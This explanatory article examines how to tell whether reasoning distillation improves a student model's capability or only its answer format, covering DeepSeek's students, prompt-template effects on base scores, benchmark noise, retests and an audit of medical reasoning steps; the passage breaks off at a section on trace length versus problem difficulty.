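# Measuring whether reasoning distillation improved a student's capability or only its output format

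## What reasoning distillation trains, and what a higher score can mean

Reasoning distillation trains a language model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers many questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and writes out its working before each final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace. Developers then fine-tune a weaker model on the traces and answers, meaning they continue its training on this new text. The weaker model is called the base model before fine-tuning and the student afterwards. Here, a base model may be a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has also been trained to answer requests.

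Distillation is older than reasoning models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes its classical form, in which a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A simpler variant uses only the text that the teacher writes, so developers don't need access to the probabilities. Reasoning distillation usually uses this variant, with very long texts.

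Students usually score well above their base models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with automatic marking. The reason for the increase is harder to determine. The student may have learned to put its answers where the marking program can find them. It may reliably solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally, or it may solve problems that the base model could not solve at all. The explanation matters a lot to anyone deciding whether a small, cheap model can replace a large one on unfamiliar work.

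### How DeepSeek made its students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, together with six smaller students. Much of R1's ability came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model trains on its own attempts and is rewarded when its final answer is verified as correct. R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, was rewarded equally for giving a correct answer and for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. On maths problems, it could earn the reward for correctness only if it put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could read it.

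*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company built the students' training data. The developers collected questions whose answers they could check. An intermediate version of R1, from after its first stage of reinforcement learning, wrote several responses to each question, and the developers kept only the correct ones. When fixed rules could not determine whether a response was correct, another DeepSeek model compared it with a reference answer. The developers also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained. The developers then added about 200,000 samples of general tasks such as writing and translation, some of them from older training data.

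The final count was 804,745 samples, including 395,285 on math and 211,129 on code. The math samples averaged about 6,100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and the code samples averaged about 7,400.

The last step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained each student to predict the text token by token over two to three passes through the data. Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. All the starting models except the largest, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were base models that had not been instruction-tuned. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the students, although it expected that doing so would have raised their scores further.

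On AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, DeepSeek-AI's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 28.9% of problems correctly on a single attempt, and its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student answered 72.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not write long traces, answered 9.3%. But DeepSeek-AI's table of results for the six students omits the models they started from, so it does not show how much any of them improved.

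In one comparison in the same paper, both models start from the same base. The developers trained the raw Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student. Answer format is unlikely to explain the difference, because rewarding checkable answers also teaches a model to present them properly. The student evidently gained something from the traces that the reinforcement learning run did not produce, but we can't tell from the two scores whether it was reliability, longer working or new mathematics.

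The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that other developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, adopted the R1 pipeline. It also describes a common shortcut of starting with filtered traces from existing models before moving on to reinforcement learning.

Recipes from 2026 often change whose text the student trains on. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that a student trained only on a teacher's traces may, when working alone, write something that no trace contained and then fail to reason reliably from there. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt itself, and the teacher's probabilities provide the training signal at each token. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and uses on-policy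 distillation to merge them into one student. Other teams keep the fixed traces but weight the tokens unequally, or carefully select fewer than a thousand examples; Yu, Guo and colleagues survey many such variants in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). On-policy distillation is still imitation, since the model that best satisfies its objective is the teacher, so a higher score after it is open to the same doubts.

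### Why the training loss cannot settle the question

Fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss. For a single training example, in the notation of Yu and colleagues, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y = [r; a].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the trace, $a$ is the final answer, and $y$ is the trace and answer joined together. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to token $y_t$ of the teacher's text, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss falls when these probabilities rise.

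Every token enters the sum with the same weight. A boxed number might take ten tokens, while an average maths sample in DeepSeek's data has about 6,100, so the final answer makes up well under one per cent of the terms and the rest is working. One of DeepSeek's published samples asks for the whole number $n$ at which a certain minimum, $S_n$, is also a whole number. The trace reaches $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, adds "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps, then factors 289 as 1 × 289 and finds $n = 12$. A student can lower its loss by getting better at predicting the remark, which is a habit of this kind of prose, or the factors, which take some arithmetic, and the loss adds both improvements into one number.

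The remark is part of what can be called trace form, meaning the shape of the reasoning text, including its length, numbered steps and phrases such as "wait", whether or not the content is correct. While R1-Zero was being trained to produce correct answers, its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a set of ten reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. A student's training text already contains these words, so the student can learn to use them without gaining whatever ability accompanied them in the teacher.

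The form of a student's reasoning can also improve without a gain in accuracy. When DeepSeek-AI tested a reward for keeping each trace in one language on its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the traces became more consistent in language, maths scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly. The company still used the reward for R1 because people find such traces easier to read.

Keeping only correct samples ensures that the teacher reached the right answer, but doesn't show whether the student learns better reasoning from them or only the output format. When a program has to extract the answer before checking it, the filter also favours responses in the expected format, so the training samples tend to be both correct and in that format.

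Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this loss. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *RLKD*, argue that a reasoner chooses between several possible sub-problems at each step, and that a written trace preserves only the choices made. Token-by-token training then flattens a branching process into one sequence, and a student can reproduce the look of the steps while getting the important ones wrong. They use this to motivate their own training method, and it is more an argument about the loss than a measurement of students. Yu and colleagues, when they introduce the formula, say that long traces force a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem. The formula does not imply that either. A student can lower the loss by imitating the look of the steps or by learning the structure of the problem, and only its behaviour outside training can show which it did.

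### From 45% to 75%

In a hypothetical example, a student's base model gets 45 of 100 benchmark maths problems right with one attempt at each, and the student gets those 45 and 30 more. What explains the 30 additional correct answers?

Perhaps only the format of the final answer changed. In that case, the base model had already worked out the 30 answers correctly, but it gave them mid-sentence or kept writing after them, so the grading program could not extract them. The student writes its answers in a form the program can extract, such as `\boxed{12}`, so it gets credit for them.

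Another possibility is that the base model could already solve the 30 problems, but only on about one attempt in twenty, for example. Training on traces would then have made the successful approach its usual one. This is called elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already had.

The strongest claim is that the student gained a new capability, meaning that it solves problems the base model could not solve with a fair prompt and a comparable budget of attempts and computation. The traces might have taught it a technique it lacked.

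Distillation can teach a student a new skill under controlled conditions. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four models began near zero on a skill that the teacher had, and after three passes over 20,000 prompts all four executed it correctly more than 95% of the time. When the answer depended on a fact withheld from the student, accuracy never got much above 30%, and the student spread its probability over candidates it could not tell apart. These accuracies were measured on the training prompts, and the students learned on-policy, not from fixed traces. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that a student can learn a skill almost from scratch, but it doesn't measure how much of a typical gain in mathematics comes from learning new skills.

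A higher score may have little to do with reasoning if the 30 problems, or close copies of them, were in the training data and the student remembers the answers. DeepSeek-AI removed training text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or its solution, but concedes that this misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may have leaked. It also could not clean the data that Alibaba and Meta had used to pretrain the students' base models. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates exposure to the test items from exposure to thousands of problems of the same type. After the second kind of exposure, a model may complete a familiar pattern where a model new to such problems would have to search for a solution.

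The other rival explanation is length. A student trained on 6,000-token traces tends to write long responses, and every token it writes is additional computation. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's full responses averaged 711 tokens. If the base model would also score 75 when allowed to write as much as the student, the gain comes from the larger token budget. This explanation overlaps with elicitation, since writing more may be how a student comes to use an ability more reliably.

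Suppose an examiner writes 100 new problems of the same type and difficulty after all training ends. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole gain.

| Explanation | Base model and student on the new problems, same marking | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer format | 45 and 75 | Marking by someone who reads the whole reply |
| Elicitation | 45 and 75 | Many attempts per problem for the base model |
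| New capability | 45 and 75 | Nothing at a comparable budget |
| Memorised test problems | 45 and about 45 | There is no gap |
| Longer outputs | 45 and 75 | The same number of tokens for the base model |

A higher score on unseen problems does not by itself show that the student reasons better. Testing on new problems can expose memorisation, but it does little to separate better reasoning from better formatting, because a student that has learned to box its answers will box them on new problems too.

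Real gains are also likely to have several causes. Of the 30 points, 12 might come from format, 10 from reliability and the rest from length. The split should depend on the model the student started from. A base model hasn't been trained to answer requests, so it can gain more from format alone than an instruction-tuned model can. Five of DeepSeek's students started as base models.

### Two positions on fine-tuning

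In their survey, Yu and colleagues find that researchers disagree about what fine-tuning on traces teaches. On one view, it mainly reshapes behaviour: a model adopts the form of reasoning, or comes to use abilities it already had, but gains no new ability to reason. This suspicion goes back to the imitation models of 2023, which copied a stronger model's style more closely than its competence. As evidence for this view, the survey cites students that improved after training on traces with damaged content. It also cites models that didn't learn to backtrack when trained on the shortest correct solutions, whereas models trained with RLVR did. The backtracking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shortest solutions contain no backtracking, so the failure may be due to the choice of training text more than to fine-tuning itself.

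Others argue that fine-tuning can extend a model's capabilities. They point to students that solve a wider set of problems than their base models, even when both get many attempts, and to models that combined simple skills from training to solve harder problems they had not seen.

The two views conflict only if they are claims about all students. A base model may or may not already hold most of what the traces contain. The survey reports that weak models often struggle to learn from long traces, while a strong base model, good data and sufficient training all make gains on new tasks more likely. Yu and colleagues also warn that much of the evidence is correlational. Longer traces, for example, may come with a different reasoning structure, harder problems or a different teacher, any of which could explain the gains. A result for one student is therefore weak evidence about another, and each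 has to be tested.

The tests change one thing at a time. Researchers compare the student's final-answer scores with those of a fairly prompted base model, check the reasoning steps for errors, and train students on deliberately damaged traces. They sample many answers to each problem, alter the numbers or wording of known problems, and test the student on domains the traces did not cover and on problems newer than any of the training data. They also train different base models on the same traces, or allow the base model as much computation per problem as the student uses.

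## Scoring final answers only, against a fairly tested base model

The simplest test is to mark the student's final answers and compare its score with the base model's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used this comparison to expose weaknesses in students that human judges had rated about as highly as their teacher. They fine-tuned three raw pretrained models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their main training set combined about 50,000 dialogues that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. The largest training runs used 150 million tokens.

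About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The raw LLaMA models often ignored instructions, whereas the imitators stayed on task and sounded like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, raw LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the imitator with the most training data 81%, and a second reply from ChatGPT itself 83%. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitator explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. A crowdworker without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

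Results on automatic benchmarks were different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered LLaMA's score from 17 to 10 at 7 billion parameters and from 20 to 15 at 13 billion. ChatGPT scored 31. On tests of general knowledge and coding too, more imitation data improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while a larger base model raised them steadily. But when Gudibande and colleagues trained the two LLaMA models on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling Natural Questions, the scores on that test rose to 22 and 27. Imitation could evidently improve a narrow skill that the training data covered.

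Answer format may have affected even these scores. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it exactly matches a reference. A model trained on chatty dialogues may give the right name inside a sentence and be marked wrong, while the 6,000 targeted examples had answers of a few words, as the benchmark expects. This could explain some of the fall from 17 to 10 and some of the rise from 17 to 22. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Their students learned from finished replies, mostly without long working, and the clearest failures were in factual recall, so the study does not show that reasoning distillation fails. It does show why researchers should check a student's answers rather than rely on how convincing its prose sounds.

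### How a program marks an answer

In answer-only scoring, a program sends the model a problem, finds the final answer in an agreed place in the reply, such as the last `\boxed{}` expression, and compares it with a reference answer. A good comparison accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. The program ignores the reasoning trace, so a correct answer after faulty working earns full credit. The usual metric is accuracy, or pass@1, the share of single attempts marked correct, averaged over the problems. Nwadike and colleagues point out that developers' announcements and technical reports routinely present such scores as a measure of reasoning.

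Scoring only final answers gives no credit for confident prose, but a zero doesn't always mean the model got the mathematics wrong. The program may fail to extract the answer, or the model may reach its token limit before finishing. A raw pretrained model may also solve the problem, then invent and answer another question, so a program that takes the last answer scores the wrong one.

Token limits matter most for students, since they write the longest replies. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the maximum output length for three reasoning models and found that scores fell when the limit cut traces short. Replies that came close to a limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.

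Scoring errors can hide a gain as well as create one. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) describes a multiple-choice scorer that recognised only Latin letters, so a model that had learned to answer in Greek letters appeared to have lost its knowledge and to be guessing at random. In the same project, an evaluation program left out a prefix used in every training prompt, and scores fell steadily while the model was improving.

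Distillation can make answer format worse. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on Greek reasoning traces, most of them written by commercial models. Every test prompt specified a final line, but about a quarter of the replies lacked it after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then cut the share from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards left it about the same. When the line was missing, their scorer searched the rest of the reply for an answer. A scorer that required the line would have marked all those replies wrong.

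### Separating readable answers from correct ones

To see how much of a gain comes from format, an evaluator can split accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers that are readable} \times \text{share of readable answers that are correct}.$$

In the earlier hypothetical example, a base model scored 45% and its student about 75%. Suppose the program could read 60% of the base model's answers, and 75% of those were correct. For the student, suppose it could read 98%, of which 76% were correct. Then

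$$\text{base: } 0.60 \times 0.75 = 45\%, \qquad \text{student: } 0.98 \times 0.76 = 74.5\%.$$

The student's accuracy on readable answers is one point higher than the base model's. If 98% of the base model's answers had also been readable, and 75% of those were still correct, it would have scored 0.98 × 0.75 = 73.5%. On these numbers, readability accounts for 28.5 of the 29.5 points.

That calculation assumes that the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, which is often doubtful. A base model may lose track of the format or run out of tokens mainly on hard problems. In the example, going from 60% to 98% readable adds 38 answers per hundred problems. If three quarters of them are right, the base model reaches 73.5%. If only a quarter are right, it reaches 54.5%, and the student is still 20 points better at producing correct answers. If none are right, the base model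 stays at 45% and format explains nothing. The split shows how large the format effect could be. Measuring its actual size requires checking the unreadable replies by hand, or rerunning them with a better prompt or a higher token limit.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of this kind for two of DeepSeek's students, comparing each on factual questions with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen left 1,136 questions without an extractable answer, and the student left 102. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy was 12.5% for Qwen and 10.5% for the student. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen left 2,492 questions without an extractable answer and the student left 76, while accuracy on shared questions was nearly the same, at 17.4% for Qwen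 and 17.5% for the student. A score over all the questions would have shown the students improving, mostly because they attempted more of them.

Some of this may have nothing to do with layout, because the count combines answers that the program could not extract with refusals, and a model that does not know a fact may reasonably decline to answer. Tu and colleagues also found that the students' confidence matched their accuracy less well than Qwen's did. DeepSeek trained these two students from raw Qwen2.5 models, so the instruction-tuned versions are not their exact starting points. Long reasoning may also help little with recalling facts. Restricting the comparison to shared questions leaves out any problem that only the student could attempt. The method can detect improvement, though. DeepSeek-R1 left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model from the same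 company, and its accuracy on shared questions was 34.6%, compared with 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

### How far a prompt can move the base model

Evaluators usually wrap a question in a template, fixed text that may include instructions and markers for where the user's turn ends. Fine-tuning trains the student on one template, which the base model may not have been trained on. Using that template for both models favours the student, even though the prompts are identical.

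Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt template can change a base model's score. They tested Qwen2.5-Math base models, which Alibaba had pretrained with extra mathematics, on five benchmarks. They always took the most probable next token, allowed 3,000 tokens per reply, and kept each model's weights the same across runs. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own maths template, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average ranged from 7.9% to 33.1%.

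DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter student from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this student scored 94.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The apparent benefit of distillation depends on which of Liu and colleagues' prompts is used to measure the base model's score.

| Prompt given to the raw base model | Base score on MATH500 (%) | Student's apparent gain (points) |
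|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero template | 0.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen maths template | 50.6 | 43.5 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 32.5 |
| No template | 69.0 | 25.1 |

The two studies used different settings, and the student could use ten times as many tokens, so even the last row does not isolate what the traces taught. Still, prompting the base model accounts for nearly 70 points of difference between the rows.

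Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why a bare question works so well. Llama and DeepSeek base models, given a bare question, often continued the text instead of answering, and the R1-Zero template made them answer more often. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with a maths prompt inside their own chat template and lost accuracy without the template. But *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the chat template lowered accuracy on all six models it tested. An evaluator therefore has to try several prompts for each model.

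The answer format specified in the prompt can also matter. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained the raw Qwen2.5-32B model with reinforcement learning and found its reasoning more stable when the prompt specified the boxed answers it was used to than when it specified a line beginning "Answer:".

Underestimating base models' scores has led to mistaken claims about training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with the developers' official figures or standardised tests. Most of the papers reported base scores that were far too low, and several of the trained models scored below a properly tested base. Likely causes of the low base scores included poor prompts, faulty answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings and low token limits.

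One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for format raised its MATH500 score by 16.4 points, more than half the 28.8-point gain from rewarding correct answers. In Liu and colleagues' test, removing the Qwen template raised the same model's score by 18.4 points. The two experiments used different settings, but they suggest that a large gain on this benchmark can come from getting the model to use abilities it already has.

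Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun every model. Better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too, so their analysis shows the claimed gains were unproven, not that all were false. They studied reinforcement learning, but a distillation study can make the same mistake with the same base models.

The choice between a raw and an instruction-tuned comparison model can be just as important. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the raw Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 3.3% on MATH500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. A student trained from the raw model could gain 50 points and still score below the instruction-tuned version. The raw model is the baseline for measuring what training added, and the instruction-tuned version shows whether ordinary instruction tuning would have done as well.

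A fairer comparison gives each model the prompt and sampling settings that work best for it on problems outside the test set. Choosing them on the test set would favour whichever model got more tries. Worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuning on about ten examples can show the base model the expected format. Both models also need the same answer extractor and enough tokens to finish.

### Luck on small tests

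Even a fair comparison can mislead when the test is short. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model gets half of them right with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 32% to 68%. For the difference between two models with independent errors of this size, the standard error is about 13 points, so a student could appear to gain 10 points by luck.

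Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made while generating text. On the two smallest tests, scores varied by up to 15 points (AIME 2024) and 13 points (AMC 2023, which has 40 problems). Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, moved scores by up to 15 points. One small model's AIME score differed by 8 points between computing clusters. With the settings held fixed, two evaluation programs both gave DeepSeek's smallest student 26.6% on AIME, but one gave another student, s1.1-7B, 22.2% and the other gave it 17.7%.

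Hardware can change a model's output because computers round numbers slightly differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes some differences to batch size and to the number and type of graphics processors. Even when the model always takes the most probable token, a tiny rounding difference can change one early token, after which the two traces diverge.

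Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Repetition removes only part of the error, however. Suppose problem $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being solved on one attempt. With $n$ problems and $k$ runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right].$$

Averaging over more runs reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from which problems the examiners happened to set. If the model has an even chance on all 30 problems, ten runs reduce the standard error from 9 points to about 3. If it always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the standard error stays at 9. Comparing the base model and student problem by problem can remove some of the remaining noise, because both face the same set.

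Scores also vary between training runs, which developers can see only by repeating the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, and none of the 15 fine-tuned versions they compared beat it. This is one of several reports of distillation failing to raise a student's accuracy. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40.

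Averaging scores over several tests reduces the problem. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with three seeds. The three runs scored 46.2%, 51.2% and 50.4% on AIME 2024, a range of 5 points even with eight attempts at each problem. When scores were averaged over four competitions, the range was 2.1 points. Supporting a claim about a distillation recipe therefore requires repeated training as well as repeated testing, but a buyer choosing one finished student needs only repeated testing.

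### Gains that survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with one evaluation program on one type of hardware. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, used suitable templates, and averaged ten runs on the small competitions and three on larger tests. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

Many reported gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards shrank or disappeared on retesting. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Other developers had trained it further with reinforcement learning, but only one of the nine resulting models, DeepScaleR, improved significantly across the benchmarks, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024. Open-RS3 scored 29.7%, although its developers had reported 46.7%. Tu and colleagues (last revised 2026) separately measured Open-RS3 at 30.9% with 32 attempts per problem, so both retests put it close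 to the 28.7% it started from.

RLVR did better on raw base models. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with RLVR scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, compared with 64.3% for the raw model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so ordinary instruction tuning could have produced most of the apparent gain.

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up better. The retest included the raw versions of two of DeepSeek's student models, which DeepSeek-AI had left out of its own table. On AIME 2024, distillation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 11.3% to 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 20.7% to 52.3%. But the raw models were limited to 4,096 output tokens, so these gains combine the effect of training on the traces with that of the distilled models' much larger token budget.

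A comparison with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoids that difference in limits and leaves less room for answer format. Hochlehnert and colleagues give these accuracies for four students trained on traces from larger models:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | Minerva Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 77.1 | 34.9 |
| s1.1 | 19.0 | 80.8 | 37.5 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 20.3 | 84.7 | 39.1 |
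| OpenThinker | 30.5 | 88.3 | 37.9 |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 33.9 |

All four students improved on AIME 2024 and kept their advantage on the newer 2025 competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that this kind of training brings consistent gains that generalise, but they suspect that OpenThinker2's developers selected training data too closely suited to particular benchmarks. OpenThinker2 (last row) has by far the best AIME score, yet it trails OpenThinker on the other two tests and falls slightly below the instruction-tuned model on Minerva Math.

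The retest does not report what share of answers were readable, but its scores limit how much of the gains format could explain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.1% on MATH500, so at least that share of its answers there were readable. If the same was true on AIME, at most 22.9% of its AIME answers were unreadable, and counting them all as correct would raise its score from 12.3% to only 35.2%. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0%, so on that assumption format cannot account for its whole gain. The other three students scored below 35.2%, so format could explain their gains, but only if the instruction-tuned model had been right far more often in its unreadable answers than in its readable ones.

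## What correct final answers leave out: checks on the reasoning steps

Final-answer scoring ignores the reasoning trace, so it can miss faulty steps. On a multiple-choice question, a student may reach the correct answer after ruling out a wrong option for a false reason, or after making a mistake that a later step happens to correct. The student's accuracy can therefore rise while its reasoning gets worse.

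*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) tested how closely correct reasoning traces and correct final answers go together. It used question-answering tasks that fixed rules can break into smaller problems, so a program could check a student's trace as well as its answer. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and incorrect traces did not always lower accuracy. Most tasks can't be broken down this way, so a person or another model has to judge the steps.

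### An audit of medical reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, audited a student's reasoning steps on medical exam questions. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote solutions to training questions from MedQA, a collection of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer and used them to fine-tune their base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

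The student was better when judged by its answers. Across 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when the models always took the most probable next token, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with majority voting, which submits the most frequent of 64 sampled answers. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

For the audit, the researchers sampled one trace per question from each model and split it into steps at numbered lines, or at paragraphs if it had none. They gave a judge model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step, without the rest of the trace. They instructed it to ignore tone and confidence and to label the step's factual content as correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labeled correct or wrong.

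The rate was 30.6% for the base model, 50.3% for the student and 17.3% for the teacher. On the 784 questions where both the base model's and the student's traces reached the correct answer, the student's rate was still higher, at 37.5% compared with 22.1% for the base model.

Shorter traces account for part of the rise. The student averaged 7.0 steps per trace, compared with 8.8 for the base model. The published counts imply that the student wrote about 3.2 wrong steps per trace, roughly a third more than the base model's 2.4, and about 3.2 correct steps, down from 5.6.

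The comparison could still hold even if the judge were wrong about many individual steps. Jiang and colleagues treat the percentages as one judge's estimates and base their claim on the difference between two models under the same procedure. The difference persisted on 500 questions when they hid the correct answer from the judge (28.8% versus 46.2%), and when Kimi first rewrote each model's steps in the other's style (26.1% versus 47.7%). But Kimi made all of these ratings. Two smaller judge models also found more errors in the student's steps, but they labelled more than half of all steps uncertain. If the uncertain steps are counted as correct, the gaps shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points.

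A clinical expert then rated 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. After weighting to match the full set, the error rates were 27.4% for the base model, 40.7% for the student and 2.4% for the teacher. Kimi's ratings put the models in the same order. But if about 50 steps came from each model, the standard error of the 13-point gap between the base model and the student is roughly 9 points, so the expert's ratings only weakly confirm that the student got worse.

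The audit's finding about diagnostic steps is less certain than its overall result. Errors rose most in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, from 31.1% to 61.8%, but a judge given the correct answer may mark a reasonable alternative diagnosis as a mistake. When the answer was hidden, errors in these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance.

The effect also depends on the base model and the subject. In the table, the GSM8K (school mathematics) and ARC-Challenge (school science) rows describe separate students, each trained on teacher solutions to questions of that kind. Accuracy is based on one answer per question.

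| Base model | Test | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Step errors, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 72.9, 76.3 | 30.6, 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 74.6, 80.8 | 31.5, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8, 84.2 | 22.8, 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8, 73.6 | 31.2, 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6, 67.6 | 56.5, 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.4, 92.6 | 6.7, 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 92.6, 94.6 | 9.2, 8.6 |

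On GSM8K, the teacher's own steps had more errors (8.8%) than the base model's, so the student may have copied worse reasoning. In medicine, the teacher's steps had fewer errors than the base model's, but the student's steps still got worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable student can imitate how an expert explains things without knowing enough to get each claim right, and that checking only the option letter is too narrow a test to catch the false claims.

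They consider Mistral-7B too weak to fall into this trap, since training on the traces taught it how to do the task at all. It is unclear whether its steps improved, though, because Kimi labelled 14.9% of the Mistral student's steps "uncertain" and almost none of the base model's. If all of those steps were errors, the improvement would vanish.

The audit doesn't show that the accuracy gain was fake. The student's majority vote was correct on 159 questions that the base model's majority vote got wrong. On 152 of these, the base model had picked the right option at least once in 64 attempts, and on 123 the right option came second in its vote. This looks like elicitation, although with only four options, even a model that guessed would often pick the right one at least once.

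The student also did not simply choose an answer and then justify it. The researchers cut the traces off after each step and measured how likely each model was to give its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 for the base model and 0.64 for the student, so the student was less committed in advance. The student chose answers better than the base model but explained them less well, which matters to a doctor who reads the explanation or a developer who wants to train the next model on it.

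### Does a student work harder on hard problems?

Another check uses the length of a trace rather than its content. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that a reasoning model writes longer traces for problems that people take longer to solve. This held among problems of the same kind and across different kinds.

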